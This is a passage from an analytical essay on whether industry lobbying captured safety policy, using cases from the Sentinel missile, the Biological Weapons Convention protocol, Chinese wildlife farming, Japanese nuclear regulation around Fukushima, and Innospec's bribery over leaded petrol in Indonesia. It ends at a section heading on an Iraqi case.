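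Private interests were more involved than under Carter. A partnership of the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and other firms had taken over running Los Alamos in 2006, and a similar one had taken over Livermore in 2007. These partnerships earned fees, so more work for the laboratories could increase their profits. But a senator could support this work without being bribed, because he wanted jobs for his state or thought a smaller arsenal had to be reliable.

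The bargain resembles the free permits in the Waxman–Markey bill, because it gave something to those who might otherwise have stopped the policy. It got the treaty passed, so it did change officials' decisions, but in a way that lowered risk. It is harder to say whether Obama conceded too much. The treaty was temporary and expired on 5 February 2026, while the factories and weapons funded by the modernisation programme will last for decades. But much of the equipment was old, and any president who meant to keep nuclear weapons would have had to replace some of it. Congress also did not fully honour the deal. Budget cuts followed in 2011, and in 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium building at Los Alamos.

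### The case for Sentinel

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos around air bases in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. The Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and plans to replace it with a missile called Sentinel. Boeing withdrew from the competition to develop it in 2019, complaining that Northrop Grumman had an unfair advantage after buying a maker of rocket motors. The following year Northrop, by then the only bidder, won a development contract worth $13.3 billion.

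The military argument for land-based missiles is stronger than their critics sometimes admit. The United States has 450 silos, 50 of them empty, spread over thousands of square miles. An enemy trying to destroy them all would probably aim two warheads at each to allow for failures. This would take 900 warheads, or 58% of the deployed warheads New START allowed Russia, and such an attack would be unmistakable. Without the silos, the main targets would be two submarine bases and three bomber bases. A surprise attack could destroy those with a handful of weapons, leaving the country dependent on the submarines then at sea. If an enemy learned to track those submarines, or if their missiles had a hidden fault, the country might have no deterrent left.

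The missiles are also cheap to operate once built, and the president can reach their crews more reliably than the crew of a submerged submarine. China began building about 300 new silos around 2021, so American planners have to consider how to deter two large nuclear powers at once. Allies such as South Korea and Japan may build their own nuclear weapons if they come to doubt American protection. If the argument is right, giving up the missiles could make a nuclear war more likely.

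Critics think the land-based missiles' known locations, which make them useful as targets, also make them dangerous, because a president who receives warning of an attack has only minutes to decide whether to launch them before they are destroyed. William Perry, a former defence secretary, has argued that a false alarm could start a nuclear war in this way. Submarines don't create that pressure, because their missiles can be launched later. General James Mattis raised the danger of false alarms before a Senate committee in 2015 and asked whether it was time to remove the land-based missiles. As defence secretary two years later, he said he had become convinced the country needed them.

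### Profits, jobs and beliefs

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) have a well-organised group of supporters in the Senate, the ICBM Coalition. Its members come from both parties and represent the three states with missile bases and Utah, where the Air Force manages the missiles' maintenance. The coalition fits Olson's logic of small groups.

In *Inside the ICBM Lobby* (2021), the arms analyst William Hartung calculated that eleven companies working on the new missile had spent $119 million on lobbying in 2019 and 2020, and that the contractors had given $1.2 million to the coalition's senators since 2012. The lobbying total covers everything those companies lobbied about, including fighter jets and tax. The contributions come to well under $200,000 a year, shared among several senators who would have defended their local bases without the money.

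Profits, jobs and strategic belief predict somewhat different behaviour, so they can be partly told apart. A contractor that wants profit should prefer a new missile to repairs on the old one. A senator who wants local jobs should care most about keeping the bases and silos open, whichever missile they hold. People who sincerely believe in the missiles' strategic value should support them even where they have no base or factory to protect.

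The influence of local jobs is clearest in the decision to keep the silos. After New START took effect, the Pentagon wanted to study the environmental effects of closing some of them, but senators from the missile states got Congress to forbid spending on the study. The Pentagon then kept all 450 silos, left 50 of them empty, and met part of the treaty's limits by disabling launch tubes on submarines. Local interests probably changed the decision, but the effect on the risk of nuclear war was small because the total number of warheads stayed within the same limit.

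Belief seems to matter more to the survival of the programme as a whole. In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Representative Ro Khanna proposed moving $1 billion from the new missile to pandemic preparedness. The House Armed Services Committee rejected this by 44 votes to 12. Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming had only three House seats between them, so local bases can't explain most of the 44 votes. Donations may explain some, since contractors give to committee members from every part of the country. But the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all supported a new missile. Northrop also builds the country's new bomber, so it would not necessarily suffer if the money went elsewhere.

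Profits may have had the most influence on the choice between building a new missile, Sentinel, and extending Minuteman's life. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's costs had grown so much that the law required the Pentagon to cancel the programme unless it could justify continuing. By July the estimate had reached $141 billion, 81% more than in 2020. Most of the increase was for silos, launch centres and cables, not the missile. The Pentagon decided that Sentinel was essential and that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. In early 2026 the Air Force said it aimed to finish the restructuring by the end of the year and have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in September 2025 that Minuteman might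 have to stay in service until 2050. Sentinel's critics can reasonably ask why the Air Force once ruled out a long extension that it may now need. Sentinel's supporters reply that spare parts for Minuteman are running out.

Even the first of the four questions has no clear answer for Sentinel, because nobody knows whether removing the missiles would reduce the risk of nuclear war, and serious people believe it would increase it. Private interests have certainly acted in favour of the missile, and they may have made Congress less curious about alternatives. But the programme would probably have survived without their money.

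### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it assigns no one to check that they comply. During the Cold War, governments did not consider such weapons a significant military threat, according to the chairman of a September 2000 hearing (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

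The Soviet Union, one of those members, had helped to sponsor the treaty but was secretly violating it. Its weapons programme employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons too. In January of that year, more than 50 countries had begun meeting in Geneva to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would let inspectors look for violations.

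Biology makes inspections difficult. Tucker (1998) notes in *Strengthening the BWC* that a state could grow enough anthrax for an effective weapon in a 50-litre tank within weeks. The same equipment makes vaccines, beer and yogurt. The microbes may also have a legitimate use, because a company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin first has to produce a large amount of the toxin. Inspectors would often have to judge both what a plant was making and why.

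The draft protocol had three main parts. Countries would declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and other relevant sites every year. If one country accused another of a violation, inspectors could carry out a "challenge" inspection at short notice. Inspectors could also visit declared sites without any accusation, either at random or to clear up something odd in a declaration. Negotiators disagreed most about these visits, which many European governments considered essential.

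Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year worldwide, ten in each of five regions. In a region with 200 declared sites, each site would have been visited once every 20 years on average. Such rare visits would have been a light burden on companies, but would have done little to deter a government from cheating.

### What the drug companies feared

The main American drug companies belonged to a trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA). Gillian Woollett, a PhRMA official, set out their concerns in an essay, Woollett (1998), *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance*. They feared losing trade secrets, damaging their reputations, and having to follow expensive new rules.

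The worry about secrets was reasonable. A chemical company can often protect its most valuable secret by hiding one catalyst. In a drug plant the secret may be a living microbe, and anyone who takes a few cells can grow more. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. Violations are also harder to detect at biological plants, because inspectors can't compare the weight of what goes in and what comes out, as they can at chemical plants, when organisms multiply. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department told the House hearing that taking samples from biological plants was "out of the question", and that a modern plant could be sterilised within hours. Visits might therefore endanger honest companies' secrets and still fail to catch violators.

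Experience with inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which had come into force in 1997, was more encouraging. PhRMA declined to testify at the same hearing, where congressional auditors reported on the first seven American companies they had studied. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and those that reported their costs put them at between $6,000 and $107,000.

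A hypothetical example shows why companies still objected. If a plant has a secret worth $1 billion, a one-in-twenty chance of being inspected each year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that an inspection leads to the secret's theft, its expected loss is $50,000 a year. A large drug company would hardly notice that loss, but it would get almost nothing in return, because everyone shares the benefit of preventing germ warfare.

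### The Pfizer visit and the letter of 1998

The industry's distrust had begun before the Geneva talks. Under an agreement with the United States and Britain, Russia let foreign experts visit some of its biological sites and sent experts to sites in the West. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built in the Second World War to make germ weapons. The visit, which the State Department organised badly, left drug companies much warier of international inspections. Russia, meanwhile, refused to open suspicious parts of its own sites, and the agreement collapsed.

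For the first three years of the Geneva talks, the US government could not agree on a position. The departments of defence, energy and commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect their own secrets, while the White House's National Security Council wanted more intrusive ones. They compromised in January 1998. The table compares Tucker's descriptions of the compromise and of PhRMA's demands.

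| Issue | What PhRMA wanted | US position, January 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Random visits | None | None |
| Visits to clarify a declaration | None | A "reasonable number", which the host could not refuse |
| Vote needed to allow a challenge inspection | Three-quarters in favour | A simple majority in favour |
| Protection of secrets | The company decides what is confidential | Limits on access, negotiated with inspectors |

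The government had therefore given the industry much of what it wanted, though the Pentagon wanted some of the same things. The main disagreement was over clarification visits. In July 1998 American negotiators put forward a paper on how these visits would work. On 24 July the presidents of PhRMA and two other industry associations wrote to the national security adviser, the commerce secretary and a senior State Department official, asking them to withdraw it. Seachrist reports that the associations heard nothing for six weeks, and that the negotiators then presented the paper in Geneva anyway.

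One would not expect this from a government that an industry had captured. The letter failed and seems mainly to have increased distrust. Tucker contrasts the treatment of the drug companies, which officials had mostly kept out of the biological talks, with that of the chemical companies, whose trade association had been advising American negotiators since 1978. The association helped write the rules that protected its members' secrets, gave the chemical treaty its "unqualified support", and later helped get it through the Senate. Tucker warned that the drug companies' hostility could stop the Senate from ratifying a biological protocol.

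The two sides later found some common ground. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper of August 2000 by Klotz, Chevrier and other members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, supported declarations and challenge inspections, though PhRMA still opposed the visits.

### The rejection of 2001

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Geneva meeting that the new Bush administration would not support the protocol, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a government review had found 37 problems with the draft. Mahley argued that inspections had almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty site, but could expose American trade secrets and biodefence programmes. He also accused other countries of using the talks to weaken controls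 on exports of dangerous materials. The United States was the only country at the talks not to support the protocol, and the talks collapsed.

Three British academics quickly dissented in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), published through the University of Bradford. They called the decision a "huge mistake" and argued that several of the American objections had no basis in the text. They saw the protocol as one of several measures, along with export controls and better defences, that would together make germ weapons less attractive. They also found that the United States had submitted about 16 of the more than 450 working papers from governments since 1995, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. The Bradford group was not neutral, having spent years promoting the protocol, but the count supports its view that Washington never tried very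 hard to improve the draft.

Mahley similarly admitted in 2010 that the protocol "was never a priority objective for senior political leadership" in the US government (quoted in Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2024). Officials studied other countries' proposals closely enough to find the faults, but did not work out better ones.

A 2007 study of the drug industry's role concluded that the companies had helped to weaken the protocol, chiefly by demanding limits on what inspectors could see. These limits gave American officials more reason to doubt that inspections would work, and so may have helped to defeat the protocol. But the study put most of the responsibility on the government, whose job is to weigh an industry's requests against the national interest. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency also had reason to keep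 inspectors out, because they were doing secret biodefence research. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American researchers had built a small bomb designed to spread germs. The government said it was only for defensive research.

The evidence on the four questions is mixed. The draft protocol was available and had the support of almost every country at the talks, though nobody had shown how much it would reduce the risk. The drug companies worked against important parts of it and probably weakened them. But defence agencies wanted many of the same limits, and the Bush administration would very likely have rejected the protocol even if PhRMA had endorsed it. The change of president may have mattered more than the lobbying. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced the protocol.

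### Trial inspections and the talks since 2022

Some of the industry's own scientists thought inspections might work. In 2004 CSIS brought together more than a dozen experts with careers at companies such as Merck, Monsanto and GlaxoSmithKline, and they designed a five-day trial inspection. Inspectors would tour the plant, read its records, interview staff and check whether the answers were consistent. Companies could black out confidential material unrelated to weapons, and in the first trial the only automatic sample would be of the finished product. The experts found sixteen similarities with the inspections that drug companies already accepted from the US Food and Drug Administration. They pointed out that a 1999 law required the government to hold such trials, and that the Clinton and Bush administrations had ignored it.

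The American position stayed much the same for two decades. At a review conference in 2022, the United States said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures", and governments set up a working group to discuss these and other ways to strengthen the convention. The group must decide by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work, and in late 2026 the convention still had no inspectors.

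## Agencies that promoted the industries they policed: wildlife trade in China and nuclear power in Japan, 2003–2026

Much of the resistance to test bans and inspections came from inside the American government, where departments argued with one another. When a single agency has to both promote and restrain an industry, that argument takes place inside the agency, and outsiders rarely learn which duty took priority. China's forestry administration had this dual mandate for wildlife farming, and Japan's industry ministry had it for nuclear power.

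### Why promotion tends to win

Suppose an official oversees a plant for three years. The plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and she could order a safety measure that halves that chance. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, the measure is worth $100 million a year to the public. But it lowers the chance of a disaster during her posting only from 0.3% to 0.15%. In 9,985 out of 10,000 such postings, a strict official and a lax one would have the same safety record, and the strict official's plant might have generated less electricity.

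An official who both promotes and regulates an industry can count the new farms or reactors she helped create, and their owners know whom to thank. Preventing a disaster brings her as little credit as it brings politicians. In Laffont and Tirole's model, companies buy a regulator's silence, but they don't need to if staying silent already helps her career.

Agencies that promote an industry also make promises that later make it harder to tighten safety rules. An agency that has told a town its reactor is safe can't easily demand a higher sea wall, because residents will ask what was wrong with the old one.

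One argument for combining the two duties is that an agency that only polices an industry may be too strict, because it takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for cheap power. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and burned imported fuel instead. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident itself, mostly because people heated their homes less. Somebody has to weigh such harms against safety, but ministers can do that by hearing from two separate agencies when they disagree. This is one reason the United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s.

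By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an agency can be biased without being captured. If a government tells its regulator to deliver growth, the industry may get everything it wants without asking for it.

### Civets and the ban of 2003

SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. *Evidence of SARS-CoV-2 Related Coronaviruses Circulating in Sunda pangolins* notes that scientists found the virus in masked palm civets, raccoon dogs and ferret badgers on sale in the live-animal markets of southern China. In the spring of 2003, the Chinese government banned the trade in civets and other wild animals. In August, about a month after the World Health Organization declared the outbreak over, the State Forestry Administration published a list of 54 species, including civets, that licensed farms could breed and sell. SARS reappeared in Guangdong province that winter, and in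 January 2004 officials there had about 10,000 civets killed.

China's 1988 wildlife law required the forestry authorities both to protect wild animals and to encourage people to breed and use them. Over the next decade and a half, forestry officials and local governments promoted the farming of bamboo rats, porcupines and civets as a way out of rural poverty. A 2017 report by the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the industry's output at about 520 billion yuan ($74 billion) a year and its workforce at 14 million. Fur accounted for three-quarters of the output. Farming for food produced 125 billion yuan and employed about six million people.

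There was some reason to allow farming again. Changchun Tu and colleagues tested civets in 2003 and 2004 and found that about 80% of those in one Guangzhou market had antibodies to the SARS virus, while most of those on farms had none. The animals had probably infected one another in the crowded market. This suggests that the government could have kept the farms and closed the live markets, which would have cost farmers much less than a complete ban. Supporters of farming also hoped it would spare animals in the wild.

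But that compromise works only if inspectors can tell a farmed civet from a trapped one. *Advancing green recovery*, a review of wildlife management in Asia, warns that farms can spread disease if they don't isolate wild-caught animals before adding them to their stock, and raises concerns about quarantine and record-keeping on Chinese farms. Enforcement in the markets was poor too. *Animal sales from Wuhan wet markets immediately prior to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 47,381 animals of 38 species, 31 of them legally protected, on sale in the city between May 2017 and November 2019. A longer ban would therefore not have ended the trade unless officials had also enforced it.

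### The ban of 2020

Nobody has settled whether Covid-19 began with animals in a Wuhan market or with a laboratory accident. The Wuhan survey recorded civets and raccoon dogs but no bats or pangolins, and it included a caution against blaming the wrong source. The argument against letting the forestry administration both promote and police the wildlife trade doesn't depend on how Covid-19 began, because SARS had already shown that the trade could start an epidemic.

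On 26 January 2020 the Chinese government suspended all trade in wildlife, and on 24 February the national legislature permanently banned the eating of wild land animals. *China's Legal Protection System for Pangolins* notes that the ban extends to animals bred on farms. *Ending Commercial Lion Farming in South Africa* cites Chinese state media reports that about 19,000 farms may have closed. Some provinces paid the farmers, with Hunan offering 600 yuan for each civet. These payments served much the same purpose as the free permits in the Waxman–Markey bill.

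Peter Li, a political scientist who studies China's animal industries, has argued that wildlife farmers had far more influence over policy than their small share of the economy would suggest. He may be right, but the evidence is thin. China has no public register of lobbying, and historians have no letters like the lead companies' to show what the farmers asked for and how officials replied. The public record mainly shows the forestry administration's own actions, and an agency with its mandate might have taken all of them without pressure.

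The speed of the ban also counts against the idea of a powerful lobby. Once the national leadership took an interest, it closed a food business worth $18 billion a year within weeks. The exemptions suggest a lobby's influence more strongly. The ban left out fur and medicine, and in May 2020 the agriculture ministry classed raccoon dogs, one of the species that had carried SARS, as livestock that farmers may keep for their fur. A lobby for the largest part of the industry would have wanted this, but one would also expect it from a government that set out to stop people eating wild animals and thought less about the other risks. The forestry administration still has both duties. In November 2024 it issued a notice, jointly with the medicines regulator and another agency, that treats pangolin scales as a medical resource and supports the breeding of pangolins.

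In 2003, China partly repealed a risk-reducing policy it had just adopted. Farmers and traders gained from the repeal, but there is little evidence that they pushed for it, so we cannot tell whether they changed the decision. There were other strong causes. SARS had disappeared, diners wanted the meat, and officials were under orders to raise rural incomes. The dual mandate explains the repeal reasonably well without any capture in the strict sense.

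### What Japan's regulators knew

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water flooded the emergency generators, the cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The National Diet, Japan's parliament, then set up an investigation commission (NAIIC) with legal power to demand documents, so more is known about what Japanese officials did than about what their Chinese counterparts did.

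The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had the main responsibility for safety. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

The main warning came in July 2002, when a government panel of earthquake researchers concluded that an unusually destructive kind of tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The panel put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any one stretch. TEPCO was designing for a wave of 5.7 metres, using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published that February. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) found that power companies had been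 improperly involved in choosing the method and that NISA accepted it without checking that it was valid. From 2006, both TEPCO and NISA knew that a wave reaching the level of the main reactor buildings, 10 metres above the sea, could cut off all the plant's power.

In the spring of 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated from the 2002 warning that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. A timeline TEPCO released after the accident shows that the company then asked the civil engineers' society to review the assumptions behind such calculations. TEPCO built no tsunami defences in the meantime, and it told NISA about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

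TEPCO estimated that a wave higher than the plant was designed to withstand would come about once in 10,000 years, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter from the government's separate inquiry. The earthquake panel's estimate of 6% over 30 years works out to about once in 500 years. If such an earthquake would flood the plant, even an engineer who gave the panel only a 50% chance of being right should have expected a flood about once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as TEPCO did.

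On 3 March 2011, TEPCO also asked the education ministry, which was helping to revise the panel's assessment, to change a passage about a great tsunami in the year 869, because the draft read as if such events happened often. The ministry said it would consider making misleading phrases clearer. The 2011 tsunami struck eight days later, and the panel rewrote the whole text.

### The regulator's request for an excuse

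The clearest sign of capture dates from 1992, when a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission was discussing whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (The Japan Times, 2012) reports that the commission's secretariat asked the power companies to "write a composition" explaining why they need not consider blackouts longer than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that existing arrangements were safe enough, the group put TEPCO's text in its report, and the guideline did not change. At Fukushima, workers took more than a week to restore outside power. NAIIC's summary attributes the secretariat's request to NISA, but NISA did not exist until 2001.

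NAIIC found a similar pattern in later years. After the earthquake rules changed in 2006, NISA told TEPCO to recheck its old reactors by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA let it. In 2010, when regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents, the companies lobbied through their trade association to slow the change. They feared that new rules would force them to rebuild old reactors and would help people who were suing to close them. The regulators had much the same fears. From 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission had held back from improving evacuation planning, partly because the changes might alarm residents who had often heard that the plants were safe.

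Officials could also hope for jobs in the industry after leaving government, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". METI reported in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had taken posts with power companies over 50 years, little more than one a year. Toru Ishida, who had headed the ministry's energy agency until August 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO the following January and resigned a few weeks after the accident. An amendment in force since 2008 barred officials from arranging such jobs for one another, but The Tokyo Foundation says repeated attempts to tighten the rules had little effect. However, nobody has linked a particular job to a particular decision about Fukushima.

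NAIIC concluded that the accident was "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It called their relationship a typical example of regulatory capture, in which supervision had effectively stopped. But NAIIC also accused TEPCO of obeying METI and leaving the ministry to take responsibility. Japan had wanted nuclear power since the oil crises of the 1970s, and the companies were carrying out national policy as well as making money.

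### Complacency, culture or capture?

The government's own inquiry, which interviewed 772 people, put much less emphasis on collusion. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012) blamed a "myth of safety" that both operators and officials had come to believe, and said that TEPCO "lacked a sense of urgency and imagination". NISA was also short of staff and busy with earthquake reviews.

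The science supports part of this. Seismologists told the inquiry that hardly anyone had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the trench. They had disagreed about the 2002 warning, and in 2006 the government's disaster council omitted the danger off the Fukushima coast from its plans. Several experts on its panel had wanted to include places with no recorded earthquakes. But listing an earthquake created legal duties to prepare for it, and the council's staff thought they needed stronger evidence to do that. Power companies don't seem to have had any part in the decision.

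Complacency explains the 1992 request less well. The officials had already settled on the answer and wanted the companies to supply the reasons. They may well have believed the answer, but by letting TEPCO write the justification, they gave up the best chance of finding out that it was wrong.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the doctor who chaired NAIIC, added a third explanation. In his preface to the English summary, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan", rooted in obedience, groupthink and a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's findings, because the companies' lobbying would hardly have mattered if anyone would have done the same. Daniel Aldrich, an American political scientist, found the explanation unsatisfying. He told Scientific American that people in Japan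 have always moved between government and industry jobs, but that this is not specific to the country. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, later argued that this culture and the industry's lobbying worked together, since people who never dissent make it easier for an industry to keep its regulator friendly.

Other Japanese plants show that neither national culture nor regulatory capture made the accident inevitable. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, to the south, the operator had been raising the wall around its seawater pumps since the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was almost finished when the tsunami came, and two of the three emergency generators kept running. Both companies had the same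 national culture and regulator as TEPCO. NISA failed to make TEPCO take the sort of precautions that they had taken voluntarily.

### What the courts decided

Thousands of evacuees sued the government for failing to regulate TEPCO. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that if METI had ordered defences, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall based on its 2008 calculation, which put the highest water at the southern end of the site. The real tsunami was much bigger and also came in from the east, so the majority concluded that the plant would probably have flooded anyway.

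Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the government should also have required watertight doors and rooms, which would have worked whichever direction the water came from. The accident gives this view some support, because one air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the tsunami, and reactors 5 and 6 shut down without core damage. NAIIC thought that emergency measures the United States had ordered after the September 2001 attacks might also have prevented the accident. NISA knew about these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO.

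Lower courts have followed the majority. On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees, holding that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total; the evacuees had asked for 2.9 billion (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

TEPCO's former executives have mostly won in court as well. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit, but a higher court overturned the judgment in June 2025. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents on charges of professional negligence. The former chairman, their co-defendant, had died the year before. The judges in both 2025 rulings doubted that the 2002 warning was solid enough for the executives to have foreseen such a tsunami.

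These rulings address a narrower question than whether the industry had captured its regulator. A court can clear the government on the ground that a sea wall would have failed, even if officials never seriously considered building one. The rulings still weaken the claim that capture caused the accident.

The four questions can be answered more firmly for Japan than for China. Policies that would have reduced the risk were available, and some, such as watertight doors and plans for a long blackout, would have cost little compared with a meltdown. The power companies worked against stricter rules for years. Their influence probably changed some decisions, most clearly the timetable for the earthquake checks. It is harder to tell whether it changed the blackout guideline, because the officials who asked TEPCO for its excuse seem to have already made up their minds. National energy policy, disagreement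 among scientists and an honest belief that the plants were safe would have slowed even a fully independent agency, though it would have had less reason to avoid asking whether they were safe.

### The new regulator

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. Since July 2013 the authority has been able to apply new safety rules to old reactors, which NISA never could. Kurokawa and Ninomiya nevertheless called the changes "cosmetic" in 2018, citing a 2016 review in which international experts found that Japanese inspectors were not free to go where they wanted.

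That verdict now looks too harsh. Parliament has since given inspectors wider access. In April 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security lapses, and kept the order in force for more than two years. In November 2024 it refused a restart outright for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

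Some of the old arrangements have returned. In 2023 parliament gave METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, the power to decide how long reactors may run, although the authority must still approve their safety as they age. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change. The authority also borrows staff from the companies it regulates. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement from an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports that the number of borrowed staff has risen markedly since 2012 and that some work in the departments that issue licences. They may not handle their own employers' business, and the group concedes that they are a fairly small part of a staff of 1,064.

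The authority's worst failure so far came from trusting a company's figures. To restart two reactors at Hamaoka, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, Chubu Electric had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might suffer. The company told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Its staff had actually picked a wave they liked and then chosen 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). As in Weatherall and colleagues' model, choosing which real results to report can mislead as badly as inventing results.

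The authority accepted Chubu's figure as reasonable in September 2023, and the company did not admit the problem until January 2026. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The president and chairman resigned, and the company said it would withdraw its applications. On 9 December the authority gave the case the most serious of its four ratings and ordered further inspections, according to Xinhua's *日本监管部门将滨冈核电站数据造假定为最严重级别* (2026).

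Chubu's fraud is embarrassing for the authority, but it isn't evidence of capture. Chubu's staff evidently thought they had to cheat to get past the new reviewers, whereas TEPCO had put off its earthquake checks for more than six years simply by changing the date.

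## Bribery proved in court: leaded petrol in Indonesia and power plants in Ohio, 2002–2026

Nobody has shown that Japan's power companies paid for a particular decision, but courts have established payments in two other cases. A British chemical company bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying lead for petrol, and an American electricity company paid about $60 million to win a state law. Because the payments are proven, these cases are a good test of how much bribery can explain by itself.

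### The last big maker of tetraethyl lead

The Associated Octel Company, which became Innospec in 2006, made tetraethyl lead at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. According to the Court of Appeal's *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014), by 2001 it was the only major manufacturer left, and its main customers were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia. Lead still brought in most of its income. The company knew this was a "sunset industry", so it had a lot to gain from every extra year a customer kept buying.

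In October 1999, Indonesia's energy minister ordered an end to leaded petrol by 2003, starting with Jakarta in 2001, as reported in Petromindo's *Unleaded premium available by April*. A 2001 study found elevated lead levels in the blood of 35% of the Jakarta children it tested, according to USAID's *Getting the Lead Out*.

Innospec sold lead to Indonesia through a local agent, PT Soegih Interjaya, and paid it a commission, usually 5% to 8% of each sale. The agent used part of this money to bribe officials at the state oil company, Pertamina, and in the government. In the period the court examined, these sales came to just over $170 million and the commissions to just over $11.7 million. The court could not say how much of the commission became bribes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2010) puts the Indonesian bribes at about $2.9 million between 2000 and 2005, while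 The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* puts them at more than $8.5 million.

One scheme involved the energy ministry's oil and gas directorate, which had required unleaded petrol by 2003, according to the clean transport research group ICCT (2021). *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) quotes British prosecutors as saying that Innospec kept a "Rachmat Sudibyo Fund" to pay the man who ran the directorate until August 2002. The Jakarta Post (2010) reported that Sudibyo denied taking bribes. The SEC's complaint did not name the official but described one with the same career. It alleged that the company agreed to pay this official $40 a tonne on orders above 4,000 tonnes in a year and $50 a tonne on orders above 5,000, so he would have earned more if Indonesia used more lead.

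Innospec's managers rarely called this bribery, writing instead of "special funds", "promotion" and "cranes". The SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against Paul Jennings, a former chief executive, also lists "the Indonesian Way" and "TEL optimization". The most revealing name was that of the "Lead Defense" fund. In May 2004 one of the agent's employees told Innospec that the agent was working hard to stop officials switching to unleaded fuel in January 2005, and might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities".

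The bribes were small relative to the sales they secured. In January 2005 the agent won an order from Pertamina for 446.4 tonnes, worth $4.8 million in sales and $1.9 million in profit. The SEC alleged that Innospec paid $300,000 for the order, partly by raising the agent's commission from 6% to 10%, on the understanding that a Pertamina official would receive the money. Jennings's predecessor had told him that bribery was "a small cost" to the company and had always been how things worked.

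### The Iraqi test

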